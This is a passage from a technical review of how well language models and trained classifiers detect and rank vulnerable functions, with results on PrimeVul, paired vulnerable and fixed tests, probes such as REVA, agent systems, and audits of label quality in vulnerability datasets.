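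The other method was contrastive learning, which trains a network to give functions with different labels dissimilar representations. The better of two versions reached an F1 of 24.46%, but the miss rate rose slightly, from 89.21% to 90.50%. Guo and colleagues also compared seven remedies for imbalance on nine older datasets, and none was best on every measure.

### What 89% misses mean for a ranking

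Ding and colleagues reasonably conclude that these models aren't ready to certify code as safe, because a tool that misses nine flaws in ten can't do that. But an agent that only needs a place to start looking can tolerate misses if enough of the functions at the top of its list are vulnerable.

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, a base rate of 2.7%. When false alarms are limited to 0.5% of the benign functions, or 126, UniXcoder misses 89.21% of the vulnerable ones and finds 75. Its 201 highest-scoring functions therefore include 75 vulnerable ones, a precision of 37% and a lift of about 14. Choosing 201 functions at random would find about five.

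The same calculation works for the other models. The last three columns of this table follow from the misses and the size of the test set:

| Model | Parameters | F1 | Misses | Vulnerable functions found | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 19.70% | 89.93% | 70 | 36% | 13 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 20.86% | 88.78% | 78 | 38% | 14 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 21.43% | 89.21% | 75 | 37% | 14 |
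| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 19.61% | 91.51% | 59 | 32% | 12 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 18.05% | 89.64% | 72 | 36% | 14 |
| StarCoder2, trained on BigVul | 7 billion | 3.09% | 96.83% | 22 | 15% | 5.5 |

Even the model with an F1 of 3.09% has a lift of 5.5. Its F1 was low largely because it flagged very few functions. Its accuracy and F1 imply that only about 80 functions scored above 0.5, and about 12 of those were vulnerable. The larger models did no better than the small ones, at least in this generation.

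Some of the false alarms are an artefact of the test. At the 0.5 threshold, UniXcoder wrongly flagged about 230 functions, and roughly 75 of these were the fixed versions of vulnerable functions. A program normally contains just one version of each function, so an agent searching for unfixed flaws wouldn't encounter both. In tests on pairs, these models can hardly tell the two versions apart, but this matters less when the aim is to find a suspicious function for the first time.

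### Why the 37% may not carry over to a real program

The 37% depends on a base rate much higher than a real program's. In the version of Linux that Du and colleagues used to evaluate LEOPARD, 1 function in 1,910 was known to be vulnerable. If UniXcoder kept the same recall and false positive rate there, its precision would be about 1.1%, or one vulnerable function in every 90 flagged. That is still a lift of more than 20, but both rates could easily differ in a whole program.

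PrimeVul's benign functions come from the same commits as the fixes, which could make the test too hard or too easy. Functions near a flaw probably resemble the vulnerable one more than the average function does, which makes them harder to rule out. But the test leaves out most of each program, and a classifier may raise false alarms on the omitted code. LineVul's many false alarms on Real-Vul suggest that this can happen.

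The test also pools functions from many projects. Some projects and files have a higher share of vulnerable functions than others, so a model could gain some of its lift by recognizing which project a function came from. That wouldn't help an agent ranking the functions of one program. Ding and colleagues don't report results within single projects, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Newer results and the return of function length

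Two newer studies on the full, unpaired test set suggest that the trained models depend heavily on superficial features. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as the number of local variables, the depth of nested code and the number of "goto" statements. Over ten runs, its mean F1 was 20.32%, against 20.69% for UniXcoder. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's F1.

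They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision going down the ranking until every vulnerable function has been found. The classifier scored 13.8%, UniXcoder 13.3% and a random order 2.3%. GPT-4o, which classified 2,000 of the test functions without any training for the task, scored 2.5%. Training clearly helped, but starting from a language model worked no better than starting from a list of counts.

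Two models can get the same score for different reasons, so Weissberg and colleagues added the 23 counts to the language models' inputs. F1 changed by less than 0.14 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models already had this information. In a second test, on real edits to the functions, changes in the counts explained 42% of the variation in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, but almost none for StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5. Those two models may use different clues. If so, the clues were no more useful, since both models scored lower than UniXcoder.

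Bian and colleagues compared trained models with an even simpler rule that uses only the length of each function. The table shows some of their results from November 2026. SVulD is a version of UniXcoder with extra training to distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixed versions.

| Method | AUC | AUC among functions of similar length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 | 15.3% | 31.7% |
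| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 | 18.1% | 29.6% |
| UniXcoder | 0.826 | 0.687 | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 | 18.3% | 28.8% |
| SVulD | 0.851 | 0.702 | 20.0% | 36.4% |

Precision is lower here than in the 37% calculation because Bian and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the tuning data, and these flag many more functions. UniXcoder flagged about 1,280 functions, or 5% of the test set, with a lift of 6.6. The length rule flagged the longest 5.6% of functions and caught 32% of the vulnerable ones, which is a lift of 5.7 at nearly the same recall as UniXcoder. Du and colleagues found a similar share, 34%, of vulnerable functions in the longest 5% of functions in their 11 projects.

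Length works so well because the share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's training set rises from 0.27% among the shortest fifth to 9.38% among the longest fifth. Among functions of similar length, UniXcoder ranked the vulnerable one higher 69% of the time, so it also picks up something besides length. But length does affect scores directly. When Bian and colleagues inserted unrelated comments into 133 vulnerable functions, CodeBERT's score rose in about 98% of cases, although comments don't change what a program does.

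They then built a classifier that relies less on length. Its AUC was 0.806, compared with 0.836 when the same network received each function's actual length. Length helps predict vulnerability in this dataset, so relying on it less makes the overall ranking worse.

The scores have barely changed since 2024. SVulD's precision and recall give an F1 of about 26%, just above Ding and colleagues' result with contrastive learning. A simple word-count classifier did about as well. Many other recent studies can't show whether classifiers have improved, because they test on small or balanced sets of functions. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used 526 functions from PrimeVul, and *AEGIS* (2026) used 435 vulnerable functions and 435 fixed ones.

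There is less evidence for languages other than C and C++. Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and Dahlén (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models*, fine-tuned similar models for JavaScript, PHP, Java, Python and Go, and got F1 scores between 24% and 70%. But between 17% and 47% of the functions in their data were vulnerable, and the labels came from CVEfixes. According to audit figures that Ding and colleagues cite, only about half of the "vulnerable" labels in CVEfixes are correct.

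Neither Weissberg and colleagues nor Bian and colleagues report how many of the 201 longest functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so we can't tell how much of UniXcoder's 37% precision an agent could get just by sorting the functions by length. That comparison would be the most useful one for an agent with a small budget.

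## Tests on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions

A classifier can do fairly well on PrimeVul by favouring long functions or functions from projects with many flaws. In a paired test, the model separately judges a vulnerable function and the developers' fixed version, and it gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. Length and project are almost useless as clues here because both versions come from the same project and often differ by only a few lines. Ding and colleagues, who introduced this test along with PrimeVul, kept only pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text.

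### The four outcomes

In this invented pair, each version returns one entry from a table. This is the vulnerable version:

```c
int get_entry(int *table, int size, int i) {
    return table[i];
}
```

This is the fixed version:

```c
int get_entry(int *table, int size, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= size) return -1;
    return table[i];
}
```

If a caller asks for entry 12 of a table with 10 entries, the vulnerable version reads memory outside the table, which could crash the program or reveal private data. The fixed version adds one line, a bounds check, that prevents this.

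A model's two verdicts can combine in four ways. The last two columns show how often each combination occurred when Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024 on 564 pairs, with instructions to reason step by step:

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | flagged | cleared | 12.94% | 22.70% |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 54.26% | 26.24% |
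| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | 24.47% | 26.42% |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 8.33% | 24.65% |

GPT-4, then one of the leading models, got only a little over half as many pairs right as random guessing did.

### How a model can score below chance

A score below chance mostly reflects how a model divides its answers between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". A model that flags every function with the same probability p, whichever version it sees, gets p × (1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Such a model has no information about which version is vulnerable, but it scores 25% if p is 0.5, 9% if p is 0.9, and 0% if it flags everything.

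*AEGIS*, like Cichoń and Dmitruk, therefore subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of correct ones, which gives zero on average for any such guesser. Random guessing got 128 pairs right and reversed 139. GPT-4 got 73 right and reversed 47. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4's answers probably contained a little information about which version was vulnerable.

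This difference also equals recall minus the false positive rate on the paired functions. Recall is the share of pairs with both verdicts correct plus the share with both versions flagged. The false positive rate is the share with both versions flagged plus the share with the verdicts reversed. The share with both versions flagged is part of both rates, so it cancels out. GPT-4's recall was 67.2% and its false positive rate was 62.6%, a difference of 4.6 points.

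GPT-4's preference for "vulnerable" explains little of its low score. It flagged about 65% of the functions, and a model that flagged 65% at random would still get about 23% of the pairs right. Giving both versions of a function the same verdict lowered GPT-4's score more. It did this in 79% of pairs, while independent verdicts would have matched in only 54%.

### Why both versions get the same verdict

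Most newer models do this too. Of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would if the verdicts were independent. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of 1,000 pairs. But when a strong model gives the versions different verdicts, it's usually right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of pairs right and reversed the verdicts in only 1.9%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B got more pairs right, 20.7%, but also reversed more, 11.2%.

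Reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model tell vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran a DeepSeek model with and without reasoning on 187 PrimeVul pairs. Without reasoning, it flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions and about 27% of the fixed ones. With reasoning, it flagged 78% and about 60%. The model flagged more functions of both kinds when it used reasoning, but the gap between them stayed at about 18 points.

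Some pairs can't be judged without code from outside the function, but models also fail when the function itself contains the decisive line. Liu and Gao tested how true and false notes attached to the code affected a model's verdicts. When a note falsely stated that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, the DeepSeek model without reasoning caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when the notes were true. Yet when asked to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of these false notes.

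False alarms had the opposite effect. When a note wrongly stated that a fixed function lacked a check, the model cleared 79% of those functions, compared with 67% when the notes were true. It seems to have looked for the check and found it. The model could often read the line that mattered correctly, but in a general audit it didn't reliably give it enough weight.

### REVA: reading a model's internal state

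A probe like the ones that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained can also serve as a detector. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, built one fast enough to check each new function as a coding agent writes it. Their system, REVA, scores a function in four steps:

1. It builds a prompt containing the function and context from its project. The context includes warnings from Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, along with the places that call the function and related code from the same file. It also includes a threat model, which describes what the project does and which inputs an attacker could control. AI agents write the threat model once per project.
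2. A language model processes the prompt in a single forward pass, which means that the prompt goes through the model's layers once and the model generates no text.
3. REVA takes the model's internal numbers for each token of the function at four layers, between 38% and 85% of the way through the model.
4. A probe, which is a small separate network with 570,000 parameters, combines these numbers into one risk score.

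Lbath and Amini trained only the probe, using PrimeVul's labelled training functions. The training loss penalized the probe for predicting wrong labels and for failing to score a vulnerable function above its fixed version. In the test, REVA scored each function without access to the other version.

The tests of REVA used 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions and three open models: Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and the larger GLM-5.3-Flash. None of these is a leading model. REVA needs access to a model's internal numbers, so it can't use models available only through a company's online service.

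The comparison included two slower detectors running on the same models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VulTriage*, have a model summarize the function, add a description of its structure and retrieve matching entries from a catalogue of software weaknesses, before the model gives a yes-or-no verdict. The agents in *VulAgent* (2025) propose possible flaws, with the conditions that would trigger them, and check these against the surrounding program. These are the results on GLM-5.3-Flash, with recall worked out from accuracy and the false positive rate:

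| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Median time per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 1.3 s | $1.30 |
| VulTriage | 59.2% | 64.4% | 46.0% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 362 s | $13.30 |
| VulAgent | 52.8% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 3,495 s | $97.80 |

REVA's lead over VulTriage is well within the margin of error. On the other two models, REVA was 5 to 7 points more accurate than both competitors. VulTriage improved by more than 5 points on GLM-5.3-Flash, whereas REVA barely changed from model to model. A detector that reasons in text might therefore overtake REVA on a stronger model. Tang and colleagues reported better results with GPT-4o, including 33.8% of pairs right, but Lbath and Amini couldn't reproduce them.

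When Lbath and Amini gave the models the same prompts and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, accuracy was roughly 50 to 53%, which is close to chance and 7.4 to 8.7 points lower than with the probe. The project context contributed little. In a separate test on Muse-Glimmer-30B, removing everything except the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

The probe may have learned to recognize fixes more than flaws. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because most fixes add code. Their own probes typically ranked the vulnerable version higher in 78% of pairs when the two versions were almost equally long, but in only 55% when the fix had removed code. Lbath and Amini don't report separate results for fixes that add code and fixes that remove it, so REVA could have the same weakness.

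A flag from REVA multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by only 1.5, at least when the alternative is a fixed version of that function. REVA's main advantage is its low cost. At these rates, scoring every function in the earlier example of a 100,000-function program would cost about $130 plus the cost of the threat model, compared with $1,330 for VulTriage and $9,780 for VulAgent. Lbath and Amini suggest passing only high-scoring functions to a more capable agent, but they haven't yet measured how many of the highest-scoring functions are vulnerable.

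### Stronger models and more lenient scoring

Claude Opus 5.5 appears to be the strongest model with published results on PrimeVul's pairs. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) gave it search tools and access to the whole project. One agent lists suspicious statements in a function, and a second agent investigates each statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. SBVUL flags the function if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

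With Opus 5.5 at a high reasoning setting, SBVUL got 84 of 200 pairs right and reversed only 5. It flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions, but also 54% of the fixed ones. The table compares this result with the earlier ones, though the models faced different samples of pairs:

| Model | Pairs | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
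| GPT-4 | 564 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,000 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with REVA | 435 | 22.3% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 2.3% | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with SBVUL | 200 | 42.0% | 51.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 39.5 |

Opus 5.5 is clearly better than chance, but it still flags both versions as vulnerable more often than it classifies both correctly. Tools alone don't explain its lead. When both used Qwen3.8-27B, SBVUL scored 18.5 on the last measure and REVA scored 19.1, although SBVUL took about five minutes per function and REVA took about one second.

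A system called Phoenix has a higher published score, with 64.4% of pairs right. But according to Pinzger and colleagues, Phoenix works out what the code should do from both functions in the test pair, the CVE description, and the developers' message about the fix. An agent searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have that information.

Some of the alarms on fixed functions could be correct, since fixing one flaw doesn't remove others. Pinzger and colleagues therefore also scored the explanations, counting an alarm on a fixed function as an error only if it described the flaw that the fix removed. Under this more lenient rule, the share of pairs that Opus 5.5 got right rose from 42% to 75.5% on the same output. This means many of its alarms on fixed functions were about other problems, though it doesn't show that those problems were real.

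Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, also scored explanations. Their method, CREED, has a model list what a function does, infer what its developer must have assumed and look for conditions under which each assumption fails. In one example, a sign-in function returns the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, so that attackers can't find out who has an account. But it performs a slow password calculation only if the user exists, so attackers can still find out from the response time. CREED found this flaw and the four competing methods missed it.

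CREED, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 33 of 50 pairs right and never reported the known flaw only in the fixed version. The flaws were recent and spanned ten programming languages. With a simpler prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same model got 27 right, so much of the improvement over older scores probably comes from the model, the test set and the scoring rule. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. CREED produced 310 findings for the 50 vulnerable functions, about six for each. A pair could count as correct even if CREED reported several unrelated problems in the fixed version, so CREED could score well and still flag many fixed functions.

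### Choosing where to look is a different task

A model has to recognize that one version of get_entry compares the requested position with the size of the table to tell the two versions apart. It only has to recognize that the function uses a number from its caller as a position in memory, which both versions do, to pick the function for investigation. A ranking that puts both versions near the top gets no credit in a paired test, but an agent that follows it would open the right function.

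PrimeVul contains direct evidence that a model can distinguish vulnerable functions from other functions while barely distinguishing them from their own fixed versions. UniXcoder, one of the small trained classifiers, labelled both functions correctly in 9 of the 564 pairs and reversed the labels in 7. It flagged 13.7% of the vulnerable functions in these pairs and 13.3% of their fixed versions, but only about 0.6% of the other non-vulnerable functions in the test set, as calculated from its overall results. These other functions came from the same commits as the fixes, yet UniXcoder was more than 20 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as one of them.

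False positive rates from paired tests can therefore be a poor guide to the rate across a whole program. Pinzger and colleagues estimate that SBVUL with Opus 5.5 would have a precision of about 5% if 3% of functions were vulnerable. This assumes it would flag ordinary functions as often as fixed ones, 54% of the time. If it flagged only 10% of ordinary functions, its precision would be 22%. They haven't tested it on ordinary functions, and the 5% estimate could be right. At a medium reasoning setting, Opus 5.5's first agent listed an average of 4.8 suspicious statements per fixed function and 4.3 per vulnerable one, so it may find something suspicious in almost any function.

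Good ranking isn't evidence that a model detects the flaws themselves, because sorting functions by length does far better than chance on PrimeVul without any analysis of the code. Length could also explain part of UniXcoder's pattern, since the fixed version of a long vulnerable function is usually long too.

Success on pairs does not guarantee a useful ranking either. A model could give every function a random score, then raise each vulnerable function's score just enough to exceed that of its fixed version. It would order every pair correctly, but its ranking of a whole program's functions could be little better than random.

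Poor discrimination within pairs does lower precision in mature software, where developers have already fixed many of the risky places. The #ifdef study linked 1,170 Linux functions to flaws reported up to 2015, and Du and colleagues counted 256 known vulnerable functions in a version from 2017. If a model ranked all of these functions at the top but couldn't tell which ones still needed fixing, about 18% of them would be vulnerable. This estimate is rough because the counts come from different studies and some of the older functions may no longer exist. Even so, 18% would be a lift of more than 300, and the agent doing the deep analysis could then check which functions were already safe.

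## Can a function be judged on its own? Audits of the datasets

The vulnerable version of get_entry returns whatever is at the position its caller requests. The function is harmless if every caller checks the position first, but its own code doesn't show whether they do. A context-dependent vulnerability is a flaw whose existence depends on code outside the function. If most flaws are of this kind, many benchmarks don't give models enough code to determine whether a function is vulnerable.

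To find out how common that is, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, first surveyed the 81 papers on vulnerability detection with machine learning that leading software engineering and security venues published between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to classify a single function as vulnerable or not. Among the papers from 2024, the share was 95%.

### An audit of 390 functions

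Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" at random from each of three popular datasets (BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul). Two security researchers independently read each function, the commit that changed it and any CVE report. They had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of a security flaw and, if so, whether someone could identify the flaw from the function's text alone. Their initial answers matched for 82% of functions on the first question and 98% on the second, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours.

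Only 151 of the 300 functions turned out to be vulnerable, mostly because security commits also change functions that aren't at fault. All 151 needed outside context. These are the types of missing context, added up over the three datasets:

| What one would need to know | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 | 48% |
| What callers pass in | 64 | 42% |
| Global variables and build settings | 9 | 6% |
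| How the program defines a data type | 3 | 2% |
| The system the program runs on | 2 | 1% |

The second row depends partly on a convention. When developers could have added the missing check to either the function or its caller, the researchers attributed the vulnerability only to the function.

Next they took 30 functions labelled "secure" from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. Adding the 151 gives 233 of 241 functions (97%) for which a reader couldn't tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable.

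One of their examples is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine learning models on phones and other small devices. The function splits a block of numbers into equal parts, and its caller sets the number of parts. Simplified, the important lines are:

```c
if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return ERROR;
slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
```

The % operator gives the remainder of a division. With an input size of 12 and 3 parts, the remainder is 0 and each part has a size of 4. With 5 parts, the remainder is 2 and the function returns an error. With 0 parts, the program divides by zero and crashes on the line that should reject bad requests. The function doesn't rule out zero parts, but it's possible that all of its callers do. A reader who saw only these lines couldn't prove that the program was vulnerable, but would have good reason to check the callers.

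### High scores from word counts

If these functions don't contain enough information for a verdict, it is odd that models score so well on them. Risse and colleagues tested one explanation by training a gradient boosting classifier on nothing but how often each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column of this table, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, gives the score for flagging everything:

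| Dataset and measure | Word counts | Leading model | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 86% | 96% | 9% |
| Devign, F1 | 62% | 68% | 65% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% | 48% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% | 10% |

The word counts did strikingly well only on BigVul. On Devign, they had a lower F1 than flagging every function, which itself scored only three points below the leading model. On DiverseVul, they were almost useless. On BigVul, a classifier that ignored word order came within about ten points of the best published score. Such a classifier can't detect whether a check comes before or after the memory access it should protect, so a high F1 on BigVul is poor evidence that a model's predictions depend on the logic of the code.

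Risse and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the leading models use the same shortcut. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It traced the predictions of models trained on BigVul back to individual lines and found that most correct flags were due to lines outside the flaw. One model may have learned to associate memcpy, a function that copies memory, with vulnerability in general.

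A clue like memcpy can be useful for ranking. Code that copies memory is riskier than code that formats a date, so an agent could reasonably open it first. But word counts can also pick up quirks of the dataset, such as near-copies of training functions in the test set, which wouldn't help in a new program. An F1 score doesn't distinguish real signs of risk from these quirks.

### What missing context does to a ranking

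Risse and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no classification of isolated functions is not a sound way to evaluate vulnerability detectors. Their conclusion is convincing for yes-or-no answers, but ranking functions requires only probabilities, which a model can estimate from the function alone.

Suppose 1,000 functions in a large program divide by a number from their caller without checking whether it is zero, and 20 of them have a caller that can pass zero. A model that sees only the functions can't pick out the 20, so its expected precision on this group is at most 2%. But if the program's base rate is 1 in 2,000, a precision of 2% is a lift of 40.

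More generally, the best score a model can give a function from its text is the probability that a function with that text is vulnerable. Ranking by those probabilities gives an expected precision at k equal to the average of the k highest, and no ranking that uses only the text can be expected to do better. Missing context therefore limits precision, and nobody seems to have measured that limit in a real program. On PrimeVul it can't be very low, at least by the dataset's labels, since UniXcoder used only function text and still reached about 37% precision among its 201 highest-scoring functions.

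The 82 successes with "secure" functions don't lower this ceiling much, because they show that nearly any function could be vulnerable in some context, not how often such contexts occur. For example, almost any function that takes a pointer will crash if its caller passes an invalid one, but in most programs most callers pass valid pointers.

Some flaws also leave an obvious mistake in the function, even if only its callers determine whether an attacker can exploit it. *Look Here, Then Decide* gives an example from cJSON, a library for reading data files. A loop should stop at the first character that isn't a digit, but part of its test checks the first character of the text every time instead of the current one, so letters after the first digit become part of an array index. A careful programmer could spot this without seeing any other code. Intern-Decision-4B, the small model in that study,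 scored the vulnerable version 0.307 and the fixed version 0.294. Over 71 such pairs and 200 unrelated benign functions, its AUC was 0.73 for separating vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, but only 0.56 for separating them from the fixed versions. Its scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking functions, but of very little use for deciding whether a particular function was vulnerable.

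Supplying missing context often hasn't helped much so far, so its absence may not be the main obstacle. REVA was about as accurate without the project context, although Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), added context made some models much less accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on C code fell from 75.6% to 51.0% when the prompt included the functions that the code calls, and to 68.8% when it included the callers. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 79.5% with one type of added context, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash seemed better at ignoring irrelevant context.

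These results are consistent with the audit. The check that determines whether a function is vulnerable may be several calls away, outside the code the researchers added, and the extra code may make the function harder for a small model to assess. The results suggest that adding neighbouring functions helps little in a low-compute screening step, and that context is more useful in deep analysis, where an agent can choose what to read.

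Liu and Böhme take a different approach with CREED. Its findings are conditional, so someone has to check each one against the rest of the program. They measure this effort by the number of findings a reviewer must examine for each known flaw confirmed, which reflects an agent's workload more closely than accuracy does.

### Flaws that appear in a different function

Even with the whole program available, it isn't always clear which function should count as the vulnerable one. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 769 known flaws in C and C++ programs and located the code that developers repaired and the statement where the program first went wrong. These were in different functions for 24.3% of the flaws. The repaired function called the one that failed, directly or through others, in 18.1%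 of all flaws, and the order was reversed in 6.2%. The chain from repair to failure involved 2.8 functions on average.

CVE-2015-8662, a flaw in FFmpeg, is one of these cases. The function dwt_decode53 reads an array at an index one below the number of levels in an image. If there are zero levels, it reads at index −1, outside the array. The developers fixed this by adding a check to ff_dwt_decode, which calls dwt_decode53. The datasets would therefore label ff_dwt_decode vulnerable and dwt_decode53 benign. Ranking dwt_decode53 first would count as a false alarm, even though an agent that opened it would see the suspicious read and be one call away from the place to repair. Precision measured on patched functions can therefore understate how useful a ranking is for about a quarter of flaws.

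Li and colleagues also tested trained classifiers on finding the function that needs repair and the function that fails, and the classifiers performed close to chance on both. They set every classifier's threshold so that it caught 80% of the target functions, and in both tests the classifiers also flagged between 76% and 82% of the others. Li and colleagues report that the classifiers are much worse at finding the function that fails, with F1 falling from about 59% to about 40%, but their figures don't really support this. F1 fell because target functions made up nearly half of the repair test set and only about a quarter of the failure test set.

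### Undiscovered flaws among the "benign" functions

Benchmarks label a function "benign" when nobody has reported a flaw in it. If a model flags a function with an undiscovered flaw, the benchmark counts that as a false alarm, so measured precision is lower than true precision.

The size of the error depends on c, the share of vulnerable functions that people already know about. If a model is equally likely to select known and unknown ones, its measured precision is c times its true precision. LEOPARD's top 5% of Linux functions had a measured precision of 1 in 384. If people knew about only a quarter of the vulnerable functions, the true figure would be 1 in 96. The measured base rate is also c times the true one, so c cancels out of the lift, which stays at 5.

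This makes lift the more trustworthy number, but only if the known flaws are typical of all flaws. They may not be, because researchers search some code much more thoroughly than the rest. A classifier trained on the flaws they found will probably favour similar code, so its lift on undiscovered flaws could be lower.

Le, Du and Babar (2024), in *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*, looked for functions wrongly labelled "benign" by tracing each repaired line back to the commit that introduced it. Every version of the function between that commit and the repair should contain the same flaw. For example, a function in FFmpeg used a variable without first giving it a value. The mistake lasted 5,121 days, about 14 years, while 258 other commits changed the function. Devign includes one of those versions, labelled "not vulnerable".

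Le and colleagues found 519 such functions in BigVul (0.3% of the benign functions they studied) and 4,551 in Devign (19%). In a manual check of 140 older versions, 6% didn't contain the original flaw. The Devign figure is still probably far too high, because an older version inherits its label from the repaired function, and Risse and colleagues found that only 47% of Devign's "vulnerable" functions were vulnerable. But the method also misses undiscovered flaws, since it finds only those that someone eventually fixed.

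Running the code can reveal flaws that no one has reported. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 rebuild old versions of programs and try to trigger a defect in each of the 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable" in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The agent confirmed 57% of the labels, rejected 19% and left nearly all the rest undecided. Human reviewers who didn't know the agent's decisions supported at least 90% of the confirmations they sampled from each dataset.

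The agent reached a decision on 57 BigVul functions that Risse and colleagues had called secure in the earlier audit, and it triggered a defect in 17 of them, or 30%. For seven of the 17, the human auditors had attributed the reported flaw to another function, and for the other ten they had concluded that the commit wasn't a security fix. Both sides could be right, because the auditors were looking for the cause of a particular flaw and the agent accepted any defect it could trigger in the function. But the agent sometimes ran a function without the context of its full program, which doesn't show that an attacker could reach the defect. All 57 functions had also been changed in supposed security commits, so the share with such defects is probably much lower among ordinary benign functions.

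Fixed code isn't always safe either. *ARVO* (2026) reproduced flaws reported by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and confirmed that more than 300 flaws OSS-Fuzz had listed as fixed still crashed the newest version of the affected program. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) ran three bug-finding tools on suspicious-looking PrimeVul functions labelled benign and got 13 kinds of warnings, including memory errors. Such tools raise many false alarms, so the warnings are weak evidence that these functions are unsafe.

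Many of the alarms counted as false really are false. *VulAgent* describes a benign function from the networking library libevent in which a competing detector reported five vulnerabilities, and a review found that all five were false.

Some newer evaluations no longer count every finding that matches no known flaw as an error. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends that experts periodically review such findings and add the real ones to the list of known flaws. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which covers faulty permission checks in web applications, has a separate verifier check each finding against the code and measures precision as the share it confirms. The equivalent for function rankings would be trying to trigger a flaw in each of the highest-scoring "benign" functions. Zhang and Chen's agent could do this, but they used it only on functions already labeled "vulnerable".

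## Experiments on getting a ranking out of a language model

In most of the tests so far, a model judged whether a single function was vulnerable. An agent choosing where to look needs a ranking of thousands of functions. *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (Gross, 2025) divides the ways to get a ranking from a model into three kinds. Pointwise ranking scores each item alone and sorts by score, pairwise ranking compares two items at a time, and listwise ranking has the model put several items in order at once.

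A pointwise score can be a number that the model writes, or it can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.6, the score can be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33, whichever word the model would have written.

The methods differ enormously in cost. The last two columns are for a program with 100,000 functions:

| Method | Model calls for n functions | Calls | Times the model reads each function |
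|---|---|---|---|
| Score each function alone | n | 100,000 | 1 |
| Probability of a "yes" token | n | 100,000 | 1 |
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | about 5 billion | 99,999 |
| Compare pairs with a sorting algorithm | about n log₂ n | about 1.7 million | about 33 |
| Order batches of 10, five times over | 5n/10 | 50,000 | 5 |

Batches need the fewest calls, though the model reads five times as much code as in pointwise scoring. A sorting algorithm skips most comparisons by assuming that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, but a language model's answers don't always follow this rule. In a talk in October 2025, Gross warned that one inconsistent decision early in the sorting can distort the final order.

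### Why scores given in isolation bunch together

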